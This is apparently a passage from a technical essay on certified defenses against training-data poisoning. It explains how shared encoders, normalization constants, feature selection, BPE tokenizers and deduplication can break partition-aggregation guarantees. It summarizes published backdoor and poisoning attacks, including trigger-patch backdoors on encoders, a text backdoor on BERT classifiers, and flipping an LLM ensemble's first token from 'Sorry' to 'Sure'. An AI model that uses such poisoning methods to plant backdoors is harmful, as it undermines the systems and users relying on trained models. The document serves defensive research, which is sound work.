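Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single classifier trained on all the labels often had a higher certified accuracy than any ensemble. On CIFAR-10 it certified some test images against 1,000 label flips, while an ensemble of 1,000 classifiers can certify at most 500 under the ordinary count. This advantage reverses for insertions. Even with a trusted encoder, a single classifier can certify no insertions, while ten shards can certify up to five under the ordinary count.

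Graph methods also let classifiers share only what the attacker can't change. In the graphs that Gosch and colleagues study, each node has a list of features, such as the words in a document, and their method, ST-GPA, assumes that the attacker can't change them. Every classifier therefore gets the features of all the nodes, and the hash function uses them to assign labels and edges to shards. Because few nodes have labels, ST-GPA also trains on pseudo-labels, which are labels guessed by a model. It produces these separately within each shard. If a model trained on all the labels produced them, one flipped label could change the pseudo-labels in every shard.

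With 80 shards on Cora-ML, pseudo-labels raised the vote's accuracy from about 40% to around 80%, which shows that a defender can make up for scarce labels without breaking isolation. But an attacker who could edit one node's features would change an input to every classifier, and could also move that node's label and edges to other shards.

### Attacks on encoders

Whether an attacker can exploit a shared encoder in practice depends on how easily poisoned images can change its features. The first strong results were for encoders trained on captioned images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-type models, which learn to match images to their captions, on 3 million captioned images from the web. Adding three copies of a chosen image with false captions made the model assign that image to the attacker's class 40% of the time. For a backdoor,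 they put a small patch on 300 images, 0.01% of the data, and gave them captions for the target class. The model then misclassified half of the test images that carried the patch. None of the attacks measurably reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

Without captions, the attacker has no text to falsify and must create the association within the images. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, did this by exploiting random cropping, the most important of the distortions in contrastive learning. Each poisoned image has a picture of the target class on one side and an unrelated picture with the trigger on the other. When the training code takes two random crops, one often shows the target and the other the trigger, and the loss pushes the encoder to give both the same features. Chen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier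 on the finished encoder, and measured how often it assigned images with the trigger to the target class:

| Training method | ImageNet-100, earlier attack | ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10, earlier attack | CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 84.8% | 67.6% | 75.9% |
| BYOL | 70.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% | 72.6% |
| SimSiam | 51.2% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 79.9% |
| SimCLR | 33.9% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 85.6% |

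The earlier attack, SSL-Backdoor (2022), pastes the trigger onto images of the target class. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the attacker added about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. For CIFAR-10, the paper also gives a rate of 0.5%, but its count of about 2,500 images would be 5% of the 50,000 training images.

Another attack, BLTO, had a success rate of 98.7% against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but Chen and colleagues put the share due to poisoning at 15.6%. BLTO's trigger looks so much like the target class that it also fools encoders trained on clean data.

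Attacks have been less successful in other tests. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, ran six image-only attacks in one framework and found low success rates and poor transfer between datasets. Two of the attacks worked only if the attacker knew what the encoder would later be used for. Noisy Alignment and BLTO were the most robust across datasets and training methods. Dai and colleagues also found that, even where attacks failed, the encoder gave similar features to images with the trigger, whatever the images showed.

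That finding is relevant to SS-DPA, which trains a linear classifier on a finished encoder for each shard of CIFAR-10. If the encoder maps an image with the trigger to the features of a typical "dog", a classifier that has learned to recognize dogs will vote "dog", even if its own shard contains no poison. Voting corrects errors that classifiers make separately, so it would not correct this one, which they would all make.

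But none of these experiments tested an ensemble on top of the poisoned encoder. The linear classifiers were also trained on far more labels than the 50 in one of SS-DPA's smallest shards, and the clean SimCLR encoders gave about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 90% for SS-DPA's vote. A better encoder might be easier or harder to poison. Carlini and Terzis also found that their backdoors sometimes worked when the model matched images to captions directly but failed once they trained a linear classifier on its features.

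The attacks are also large compared with the certified radii. Chen and colleagues still had more than 50% success on ImageNet-100 with a poison rate of 0.2%, or roughly 260 images. On CIFAR-10 they used about 2,500 images, while SS-DPA's median radius with 1,000 shards is 392. The CIFAR-10 result therefore wouldn't contradict that radius even if a defender wrongly read it as a number of insertions. Only the attack with three copies of one image is small enough to fall within such a radius, and it relies on false captions. Researchers have shown that a modest amount of poison can control a shared encoder, but not that one or a few images can do so without captions.

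### Three ways to restore the guarantee

If the attacker can change only labels, the shared encoder needs no repair. Otherwise, the simplest repair in principle is to train a separate encoder on each shard. Each base classifier then depends only on its own shard, and DPA's theorem applies unchanged. This takes about as much computation as training one encoder, because each of the k encoders trains on only 1/k of the images.

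Training a separate encoder on each shard is difficult because self-supervised learning needs a lot of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues judged deep self-supervised learning infeasible on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, and used simpler features instead. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 shards leaves 1,000 images for each encoder, and 250 shards leave 200. Self-supervised learning on each shard is more promising for a dataset of several million images, where each of 50 shards would still have tens of thousands.

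As a compromise, groups of shards can share an encoder. With 250 shards in ten groups, each encoder trains on about 5,000 images, and an inserted image changes at most 25 classifiers. By the division rule, a unanimous vote keeps a radius of 125/25 = 5 insertions. Ten ordinary DPA classifiers have the same limit, so the extra shards don't raise the maximum radius against insertions. But a flipped label still changes only one classifier, so the defender can also report a radius of up to 125 label flips. Keeping both guarantees requires assigning images to shards by a content hash, because assigning them by sorted rank would let one insertion move images between groups.

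The second repair is to train the encoder on separate data that the attacker can't change. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this, though their aim was better features. To tell 1s from 7s, they trained an encoder on the other eight digits. For Dogfish, they trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after removing all the dogs and fish. With 23 flipped labels, their Dogfish classifier was provably right on 81.3% of the test images. The same number of flips could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions.

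Such an encoder would support a guarantee against insertions when used with DPA, since the generalized theorem of Gosch and colleagues lets all the classifiers share trusted data. The defender must still check any processing between the encoder and the classifiers. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed their Dogfish features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. If the defender computes those directions from the training set, one inserted image can again change all the classifiers.

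Many projects have no suitable trusted data, and the obvious choice for them is a public encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2. Its training ended before the project collected its own dataset, so poisoning that dataset can't change the encoder. The certificate then holds for insertions into the dataset, provided that nobody later fine-tunes the encoder on all of it. The encoder's features would probably be far better than any learned from a single shard.

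But the defender now relies on whoever collected the encoder's training data. Large datasets of this kind come from the web, and Carlini and Terzis argue that at least one attacker has probably contributed to them, because no person reviews the images. A backdoor in the public encoder would affect every classifier, so the ensemble could misclassify an image containing the trigger by a nearly unanimous vote, with a large certified radius. That radius would be correct, because changes to the project's own data could not easily change the prediction, but it would cover only changes made after the encoder was fixed.

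For a dataset of CIFAR-10's size, a public encoder is still the most practical fix against insertions, because separate encoders would have too little data and trusted images of the right kind may not exist. It makes sense to record the encoder's exact version, so that a later update can't change every vote, and to state that the guarantee covers only the project's own training set.

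## Normalization constants and other dataset statistics

A shared encoder is hard to overlook. Normalization usually takes one line of code, and almost every image pipeline has it. The code subtracts a constant μ from each pixel value v and divides the result by another constant σ:

$$v' = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Usually μ is the mean of the pixel values in the training set and σ is their standard deviation, with separate constants for red, green and blue. The normalized values centre on zero with a spread of about one, which makes networks easier to train. Each base classifier applies the constants to both its shard and the test image. If the code computes them from the full training set, the reach is k and every certified radius is zero.

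### An error in published code

Levine and Feizi built DPA's base classifiers on a supervised baseline that Gidaris and colleagues had released with RotNet, and they found this leak in its code. Even when training on a small subset of the images, the code normalized them with constants from the entire training set. In a footnote, Levine and Feizi call this a minor error and say they computed the constants on each subset instead.

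"Minor" is fair for the original experiments, which measured accuracy and issued no certificates. In DPA, the same line would have invalidated every certificate against insertions, even though the accuracy figures would have looked normal.

Computing normalization constants separately for each shard changes them little and adds little computation. Suppose that the average brightness of a photograph varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean of a 200-image shard then typically differs from the mean of the whole dataset by 0.12/√200, or about 0.008. Each classifier must apply its own shard's constants to the test image, so an ensemble of 250 normalizes every test image 250 times. Label flips require no correction because they don't change the images.

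### How far nine images can move the mean

With 50 shards, DPA's median radius on CIFAR-10 is 9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker adds r images with an average value of v̄ to a dataset of n, the mean moves by

$$|\mu' - \mu| = \frac{r}{n+r}\,|\bar v - \mu| \;\le\; \frac{r}{n+r}$$

For n = 50,000 and r = 9, the mean moves by at most 9/50,009, or about 0.00018. That is less than a twentieth of one step on the 256-step brightness scale that image files usually use. The standard deviation moves by at most r/(2σ(n+r)), which is about 0.00036 if σ is 0.25.

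A shift that small would rarely change a vote, but the proof counts every classifier that might have changed as lost. To get a stronger guarantee, the defender would need a proven limit on how much a trained network's prediction can change when all of its inputs shift slightly. Such a limit is hard to prove for deep networks, partly because training can amplify tiny differences.

A simple example shows how the certificate can be false. Suppose 50 classifiers have each learned to label a photograph "day" if its average brightness after normalization is above zero, and "night" otherwise. The dataset mean is 0.47340, and a test photograph has an average of 0.47344. All 50 classifiers vote "day", which gives a radius of 25 if ties go to "day". Adding four completely white images to the dataset raises the mean to about 0.473442. If the classifiers keep the same rule, all 50 now vote "night". Very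 few photographs are this close to the threshold, but the vote count can't be used to identify them.

### Rounding the constants

The simplest repair that keeps one pair of constants for all the classifiers is to choose them without looking at the data, for example μ = σ = 0.5. Constants computed from trusted data work equally well. Freezing constants computed from the project's own dataset doesn't help if that dataset may already contain poison, because the attacker may have influenced them.

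A project that still wants constants fitted to its own data can round them so coarsely that a small attack can't change the result. The derivation here applies the capped guarantee min(r, ρ̄(x)) and is not a result taken from the literature. Suppose that the code rounds μ to the nearest multiple of 0.01. The rounded value changes only if μ crosses a boundary such as 0.445 or 0.455. Let b be the distance from μ to the nearest boundary, and let M be the larger of μ and 1 − μ, which is the furthest any pixel value can be from the mean. Each insertion or deletion changes the sum of the images' deviations from μ by at most M, and at least n − r images remain. An attack of size r therefore moves the mean by at most rM/(n − r), which is less than b as long as

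$$r < \frac{b\,n}{M + b}$$

The standard deviation needs no separate bound. Its square equals the mean of the squared pixel values minus μ². The squares also lie between 0 and 1, so the code can round their mean in the same way and compute σ from the two rounded numbers. For a dataset of 50,000 images with plausible values, the largest safe attacks are:

| Statistic | Value | Rounded value | Distance to the boundary | Changes that cannot alter the rounded value |
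|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, red | 0.491 | 0.49 | 0.004 | 389 |
| Mean, green | 0.482 | 0.48 | 0.003 | 287 |
| Mean, blue | 0.447 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 180 |
| Mean square, red | 0.302 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 213 |
| Mean square, green | 0.291 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 280 |
| Mean square, blue | 0.268 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 204 |

An attack of up to 180 changes can't alter any of the six rounded numbers, so the certified radius is the smaller of 180 and the vote radius. With 50 or 250 shards, the vote radius can't exceed 25 or 125 respectively, so rounding doesn't reduce the certified radius. Rounding also changes the images only slightly. For example, σ for red is 0.245 instead of 0.247.

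Rounding fails if a value lies next to a rounding boundary. If the blue mean were 0.44501, a single image could change the rounded value, and every radius would be zero. Moving the grid after seeing the mean doesn't help, because the grid then depends on the data too. A grid always centred on the mean, for example, would return the mean itself. The defender has to fix the grid in advance and accept the resulting cap.

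Rounding also works only for a few statistics. Some pipelines subtract a separate mean for every pixel position and color channel, which for CIFAR-10 makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 means. If these means fall at random between the rounding boundaries, the closest one will be about 0.0000016 from a boundary, and one image can move it by 0.00001, which is enough to cross that boundary.

The formula assumes that pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and that every image has equal weight. GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, contains images from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. In a plain average over pixels, the largest image would count 278 times as much as the smallest. The code should therefore resize the images first, or average the per-image means.

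### Scaling, missing values and principal components

Shared preprocessing causes the same kind of problem in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, worked out how much replacing one record in a dataset of n changes several common preprocessing steps. They assume each record is a vector of Euclidean length at most 1.

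| Step | Records that can change | Furthest any record can move | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | all n | 2/(nσ³) + 2/(nσ) | no standard deviation is below σ |
| Filling gaps with the mean | p | 2/(n − p) | at most p records have gaps |
| Principal component analysis, keeping the original number of dimensions | all n | 4(3n + 2)/(n(n − 1)δ) | the eigenvalue gaps are at least δ |

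In the last row, the eigenvalues are the variances of the data along the principal components. The relevant gaps are between the first and second eigenvalues, and between the eigenvalues of the last component kept and the first one dropped. If the code also reduces the number of dimensions, the bound doubles.

For n = 50,000 and σ = 0.25, scaling moves a record by at most 0.0027. Filling missing values with the mean moves it by at most 0.00004 if 5,000 records have missing values. For principal component analysis, the bound is 0.024 with an eigenvalue gap of 0.01. With a gap of 0.0001 the bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because two records of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

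The bounds hold only for datasets that meet the assumptions, and an attacker may be able to produce one that doesn't. To handle this for principal component analysis, Hu and colleagues' algorithm counts how many records would have to change before the gap fell below a chosen limit, adds random noise to the count, and gives no output if the result is too low. The rounding repair relies on a similar count without the noise.

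Differential privacy can tolerate small changes because its algorithms add noise that can hide them. DPA adds no noise, so the relevant column for a certificate is the number of changed records. Scaling changes every record and therefore every shard.

Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 is even riskier, and Hu and colleagues give no bound on how far this scaling moves a record. If a feature normally runs from 0 to 100, one inserted record with a value of 10,000 squeezes all the other values in every shard into the lowest hundredth of the range.

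Filling missing values with the dataset mean changes only the incomplete records. Suppose three of 250 shards contain such records and the test input is complete. However many samples the attacker inserts or deletes, the shifted mean affects only the classifiers trained on those three shards. Each inserted or deleted sample can also directly change one classifier, so r changes affect at most r + 3 classifiers. A vote of 150 to 100 then has a certified radius of 22 instead of 25. This bound holds only if the code assigns records to shards before filling in missing values, since otherwise a new mean could move a record to another shard. If the test input has a missing value, every classifier receives an input that contains the shifted mean.

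The median is often a better choice than the mean. If 4,700 of 10,001 ages are below 41, 600 are exactly 41 and 4,701 are above, the median is 41 and stays 41 after any 598 insertions or deletions, which is more than enough for most certificates. The median is not protected in this way when few records share the middle value. Filling in missing values by regression on the other columns has no comparable safety margin, and Hu and colleagues' bound for it becomes large when the columns nearly duplicate each other.

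One inserted record can abruptly change the output of principal component analysis. Suppose that 1,000 records vary along two axes, with a variance of 0.0100 on the first and 0.0099 on the second, and that the pipeline keeps only the component with the larger variance. Inserting one record at the far end of the second axis raises the variance there to about 0.0109, so the pipeline keeps the second axis instead. All the classifiers then train on different features. Here δ is 0.0001, so Hu and colleagues' bound would already have been useless.

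### Feature selection and word weights

Some pipelines drop most of the features before training. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked this step in a detector of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. One selection method they attacked was LASSO, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty drives many weights to zero, and LASSO selects the features whose weights stay nonzero.

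The attack starts from a few files with given labels and repeatedly adjusts their keyword counts in the direction that most increases the model's error. Each training set had 300 files. With less than 5% poison, or about 15 files, the features LASSO chose overlapped with its choice on clean data little more than a random set would. Two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight. At 20% poison, the classification error rose from 2% to 20%. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar files instead of the actual training set.

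Ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and tends to spread them over many features, was more robust to poisoning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that spreading the weights reduces each poisoned file's influence on the ranking of the features.

The experiments did not test an ensemble. If a defender selected keywords on the full dataset and then split it, every base classifier would use the attacker's choice of keywords, including those trained on clean shards. But a 5% poisoning rate is much higher than the rate DPA can certify with 250 shards on CIFAR-10, which is at most 125 changes, or 0.25% of the images. These experiments don't show that so few samples could control the selection.

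An attacker who can see the data may need very few poisoned examples. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that there are problems in which, with high probability, exactly one irrelevant feature is "unstable", meaning that a few poisoned examples can make LASSO select it. An attacker who knows the dataset can find that feature, but one who has to choose the poison without seeing the dataset will fail with high probability. Keeping the data secret might therefore help in practice, but it doesn't restore a certificate that covers attackers who know everything.

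The defender can select features separately in each shard, or let the shards vote on them. Suppose the pipeline keeps every feature that at least 125 of 250 shards select. One poisoned sample can change only one shard's selection, so a feature with 140 votes stays in after any 15 changes, and a feature with 118 votes stays out after any 6. If no feature is closer to the threshold, the certified radius is the smaller of 6 and the radius from the prediction vote. With many candidate features, some will probably be closer, and the cap from feature selection may well be zero.

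Text classifiers often weight each word by its rarity. A common formula is ln(N/m), where N is the number of documents and m is the number that contain the word. Every inserted document changes N and therefore all the weights. The change is tiny for common words but much larger for rare words that the document contains. In a collection of 10,000 emails, a word that occurs in one email has a weight of 9.21, and adding a second email with that word lowers it to 8.52. An attacker can change the weights of thousands of rare words by putting them all in one email.

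Rounding wouldn't protect so many weights. The defender could instead compute the weights separately in each shard, take them from a trusted collection of texts, or use plain word counts. Xiao and colleagues capped their keyword counts at 20 and divided them by 20. They fixed the cap to limit how far an attacker could manipulate the data, and since 20 doesn't depend on the dataset, every classifier can safely use it.

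### Transforms that use one sample at a time

A transform that uses only the sample itself is always safe, because poisoning other samples can't change its output. Histogram equalization, for example, spreads out the brightness values within one image so that they cover the whole range more evenly.

The traffic sign images in GTSRB vary widely in lighting, and Levine and Feizi tested equalization on them with DPA. With 50 shards, it raised the accuracy of a single base classifier from 73.94% to 80.98%, the accuracy of the vote from 89.20% to 91.84%, and the median certified radius from 20 to 23. The gain was larger with 100 shards, where each classifier has only about nine images of each of the 43 kinds of sign. A shard that small is more likely to lack some lighting conditions, and equalization reduces the effect of the missing ones.

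Levine and Feizi also resized all the traffic signs to 48 × 48 pixels. They hashed each image before resizing it so that the certificates would apply to the original files. Hashing afterwards would also have been sound for DPA, because the target size was fixed and each resized image depended only on its original. But if the code hashes images after normalizing them with constants computed from the whole dataset, a single insertion can change the hashes of all the other images and send many of them to new shards.

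## Tokenizers fitted on the full corpus

Word weights depend on what counts as a word, which a tokenizer determines in most current text pipelines. It cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, and the model receives only each token's ID number. A developer who trains a classifier from scratch usually fits the tokenizer first, on the whole corpus. If the developer then splits the corpus into shards, all the base classifiers share a vocabulary that any single document may have influenced.

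The standard fitting method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe step by step in *Data Mixture Inference*. BPE splits the text into words, usually at the spaces, and the words into bytes, which serve as the initial 256 tokens. It then repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring tokens and merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 30,000. If "th" followed by "e" is the most frequent pair, for example, "the" becomes a token. The result is an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies in the same order to any new text.

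### One document and the last slot

Each merge goes to the pair with the highest count, however small its lead. Suppose a vocabulary has room for the single letters and two merges, and the corpus has five tiny shards. The pair "a" and "t" occurs ten times, "o" and "n" three times, and "i" and "n" twice, so the merges are "at" and "on". An attacker now inserts one document that reads "in in", which hashes to shard 3. The count for "in" rises to four, and "in" replaces "on" as the second merge.

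| Shard | Text | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at on on | at, on, on | at, o, n, o, n |
| 2 | at at on | at, at, on | at, at, o, n |
| 3 | at at in | at, at, i, n | at, at, in (and the new document: in, in) |
| 4 | at at in | at, at, i, n | at, at, in |
| 5 | at at at | at, at, at | at, at, at |

Four of the five classifiers now train on different tokens, even though the attacker changed only shard 3. The fifth model stays the same, but its vote may still change because the test input may be tokenized differently. For example, the model receives three tokens instead of two for the input "at on".

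For test inputs that contain neither string, the damage depends on how common the strings are. Suppose a hash function spreads 10,000 emails over 250 shards, and m of the emails contain at least one of the two strings. The expected number of shards with such an email is

$$250\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{250}\right)^m\right)$$

This gives about 5 shards for m = 5, 45 for m = 50, 216 for m = 500 and all 250 for m = 2,000. A swap between two very rare strings may therefore change only a few classifiers.

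But the reach must cover the worst document an attacker could insert, and the insertion/deletion model sets no limit on a document's length. One email that repeats "xq" 100,000 times could make "xq" the first merge. Tokenizers usually number their tokens in merge order, so every later token's number would go up by one. A model trained from scratch assigns each token number a random list of starting values, so nearly every token would start from different values in all 250 classifiers. The reach is then k, and every certified radius is zero. Changes to early merges also spread because later merges build on them. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) gives the example of "ant", which a tokenizer may form by merging "an" and "t" but can never form that way without "an".

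The defender can limit each document's influence by counting how many documents contain a pair, not how many times the pair occurs. One insertion or deletion then narrows the winning pair's lead by at most one. If the winner led by more than r at every step, r insertions or deletions could not alter the merge list, and the certified radius would be the smaller of r and the vote radius. But for a vocabulary of useful size, r is almost always zero. If the last 10,000 merges had counts between 20 and 119, an average of 100 merges would share each count, and one document could reorder them.

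### What a vocabulary reveals about its training text

Researchers have measured how strongly tokenizers depend on their data, though with privacy in mind. Hayase and colleagues estimate which kinds of text a tokenizer's developers used, and in what proportions. Let α_i be the unknown share of category i, such as French or Python code, and let c_{i,p} be the count of pair p in a sample of that category after the first t − 1 merges. If the tokenizer's next merge was m, then m must have been at least as frequent as every other pair p:

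$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}$$

Every merge adds more such inequalities, and a linear program finds the shares that come closest to satisfying all of them. To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers per setting on 10 GB of text mixed in known proportions. With five languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for random guessing. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the typical error was a little over one point. They then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English.

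A poisoner can target the same inequalities, since reversing any one of them changes the merge list. But an estimate of proportions across gigabytes of text doesn't show how much a single source matters. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether particular data were in a training set, comes closer to measuring that. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained target tokenizers on a random half of 4,133 websites, which together held 1.68 million web pages. To test whether a site was in that half, they trained 96 more tokenizers, some with the site and some without, and checked which unusual tokens also appeared in the target's vocabulary.

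AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that it scores a site from the training half higher than one from the other half. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack reached 0.693 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 with 200,000. Comparing the order of the merges instead gave about 0.49.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain this pattern with a simplified model, in which a string becomes a token if its count in the corpus passes a threshold. Common words pass it whether or not a given site is included. But if the threshold is 200 and the other sites use a string 150 times, adding a site that uses it 80 times makes it a token. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how much of a site's text consists of tokens that are rare in other vocabularies. On the same benchmark, this raised the AUC to between 0.750 and 0.875 with at most 20 extra tokenizers.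 The gain was less consistent at a 1% false alarm rate, and the older attack still did better on the three smaller vocabularies.

Limiting each site's contribution to the counts nearly hid the sites when the vocabulary had 12,000 tokens (AUC 0.523), but not when it had 200,000 (AUC 0.725). This fits the argument about close counts, since a larger vocabulary includes more strings near the threshold.

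These privacy results show that a tokenizer depends on its data, which is enough to invalidate DPA's proof, but they don't show that poisoning a tokenizer can change the outcome of a vote. Neither membership study poisoned any data or trained a classifier on the resulting tokens. Both also tested membership of whole websites, which averaged about 400 pages, while a certificate counts single documents.

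### Poisoned text and damaged merge lists

Real vocabularies contain strings that no developer would choose. GPT-2's includes the usernames of individual Reddit users (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*). *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) cites a finding that Chinese pornography and gambling spam had polluted GPT-4o's vocabulary. The spammers were presumably advertising to people rather than targeting the tokenizer. A search of arXiv found no attack that deliberately poisons the text used to fit a tokenizer.

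In the closest experiment, Sawada and Goyal randomly deleted merges from the finished tokenizer of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, a language model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. They mention a malicious insider as one possible cause of such damage. Performance stayed fairly stable even after about 115,000 deletions. Removing almost all the merges lowered accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions only from 86.9% to 86.0% and from 65.6% to 62.8%. Longer output got much worse, with its score for resemblance to human writing falling from 0.904 to 0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1.

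Multiple-choice questions are the closest of these tasks to classification, so one altered slot in a vocabulary would probably change few votes. But accuracy averaged over many questions can hide changes to individual answers, and an attacker may need to change only one. Sawada and Goyal also tested a model that had already been trained, while in partition aggregation every affected classifier would be retrained on the new tokens. As with sorted shards, an attacker could try many documents in private and keep the most harmful one.

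### Partition defenses for text and their tokenizers

Gupta and Krishna (2023) applied DPA to text in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*. They fine-tuned a copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, on each shard of three datasets. The attacker inserted a rare trigger string into training examples and labeled them as the target class.

| Task | Shards | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, vote | Attack success, one model | Attack success, vote |
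|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 100 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 20 | 84.3% | 79.0% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Spam detection (Enron) | 100 | 99.4% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 12.9% |

With only five shards, the attack on the sentiment task succeeded 76.2% of the time. These figures measure particular attacks and are not certificates. A pretrained BERT works only with the vocabulary it was trained on, so all the copies almost certainly used BERT's own tokenizer. Like a public encoder, that tokenizer doesn't invalidate a certificate against poisoning of the three datasets.

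Gupta and Krishna's variant, Soft-DPA, does break the guarantee, for a different reason. The k models label the entire training set, and a single new model learns from these labels. The new model is k times faster at inference than the ensemble and was slightly more accurate on all three tasks. But it trains on every text, including the poisoned ones, and there is no longer a vote to limit the effect of a bad sample.

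*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) also divides the training data into subsets and proves a guarantee against backdoors in text classification. As with DPA, a tokenizer fitted on all the training data would undermine a proof of this kind.

Ghitu and Wicker's ensembles generate text instead of labels. The pretrained models behind them, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen, come with their own tokenizers. At each step, every model votes for the next token, and the ensemble adds the winner to the text. Suppose 20 models cast 11 votes for "Sorry", 6 for "I", 2 for "Sure" and 1 for another token. An attacker can change the first token by switching three votes from "Sorry" to "I". To make it "Sure", which might open a harmful answer, the attacker must switch five. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many votes an attacker must switch to make a chosen token win.

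The least robust token limits the certificate for a longer output. An ensemble of 20 OLMo models could guarantee an average of 6.14 unchanged tokens against one poisoned example, but only 0.50 against nine.

### Fixed, byte-level and per-shard tokenizers

The easiest repair is to use an existing tokenizer fitted on other text. As with a public encoder, the certificate then depends on that text being trustworthy. The main drawback is a poorer fit. A tokenizer fitted on news articles would probably break chemical names into many short pieces, which makes the input longer. Extending the vocabulary with merges from the project's own corpus would improve the fit but bring the leak back. Llama 3's developers did this, adding about 28,000 merges to the 100,000 they had copied from GPT-3.5's tokenizer.

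Byte-level input needs no fitted tokenizer. The 256 byte values are the same for every corpus, so an attacker cannot influence the vocabulary. Sequences become several times longer, so each classifier takes more compute to train and run. Each classifier also has to learn from its own shard how bytes form words, and a small shard may not contain enough text for that. Byte-level input is most attractive for short texts, or for strings such as web addresses that ordinary vocabularies handle badly.

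The third option, one tokenizer per shard, keeps a vocabulary suited to the data. The code splits the corpus first and then runs BPE separately on each shard, so DPA's theorem applies unchanged, as it does with separate encoders. Each classifier tokenizes an email with its own vocabulary, but the votes are comparable because every classifier returns either "spam" or "not spam". Fitting 250 tokenizers, each on 1/250 of the text, takes about as much counting as fitting one on all of it.

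Fitting a separate tokenizer on each shard has two drawbacks. A shard of 40 emails supports only a small vocabulary, and the defender should choose the vocabulary size without looking at the full corpus. The defender also can't use pretrained weights, because they work only with the tokenizer they came with. For most projects the second drawback is worse, and a pretrained model with its original tokenizer is the better choice if the defender can trust it.

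When the models vote on the next token, separate tokenizers cause a harder problem. Suppose all 250 models are about to write "refund". The word is a single token in 120 vocabularies, but its first token is "ref" in 90 and "re" in 40. The vote is 120 to 90 to 40, so the certified radius is at most 15, whereas a shared vocabulary would give a radius of up to 125. Each model would also have to retokenize the text so far after every vote, because the winning token may not exist in its own vocabulary.

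The models could instead write out whole words and vote on the strings. Ghitu and Wicker do something similar to save time, though their models share a vocabulary. Each model generates a phrase of several tokens, and the ensemble votes on complete phrases. Longer phrases split the votes among more slightly different wordings, which weakens the certificate. Separate tokenizers work best when the output comes from a short fixed list, such as the names of the tools an agent may call, because each name then serves as a class label.

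## Deduplication and filtering before the split

A tokenizer fitted on the full corpus changes how each shard's text is represented to its classifier, but deduplication and filtering usually run earlier and determine which samples each shard contains. Developers remove duplicates because models tend to memorize repeated samples, and they filter out samples that look malicious or useless. Both steps normally run on the whole dataset, since copies of a web page may be in different files and outliers can be identified only by comparison with other samples. But if keeping a clean sample depends on what other samples are in the dataset, an attacker can get it removed from a shard without adding anything to that shard.

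### Exact copies, near copies and two deletion rules

Exact duplicates have identical content, while near-duplicates only need to be similar above some threshold. Debenedetti and colleagues distinguish two rules for handling either kind. Delete-all removes every sample that has a duplicate, including the original, while keep-one leaves a single sample from each group. Delete-all is easier to implement, and developers have used both.

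For text, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity. The code turns each document into a set of shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words, and compares two sets A and B by

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so most pipelines use MinHash, a shortcut that *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes for a collection of Somali web pages. Each document gets a signature of, for example, 64 numbers, and the chance that two signatures agree at any one position equals the documents' Jaccard similarity, J. The code cuts the signatures into b bands of r numbers and compares only documents that match on every number in at least one band, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. With 8 bands of 8, the setting in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, the code catches about 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8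 and about 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9.

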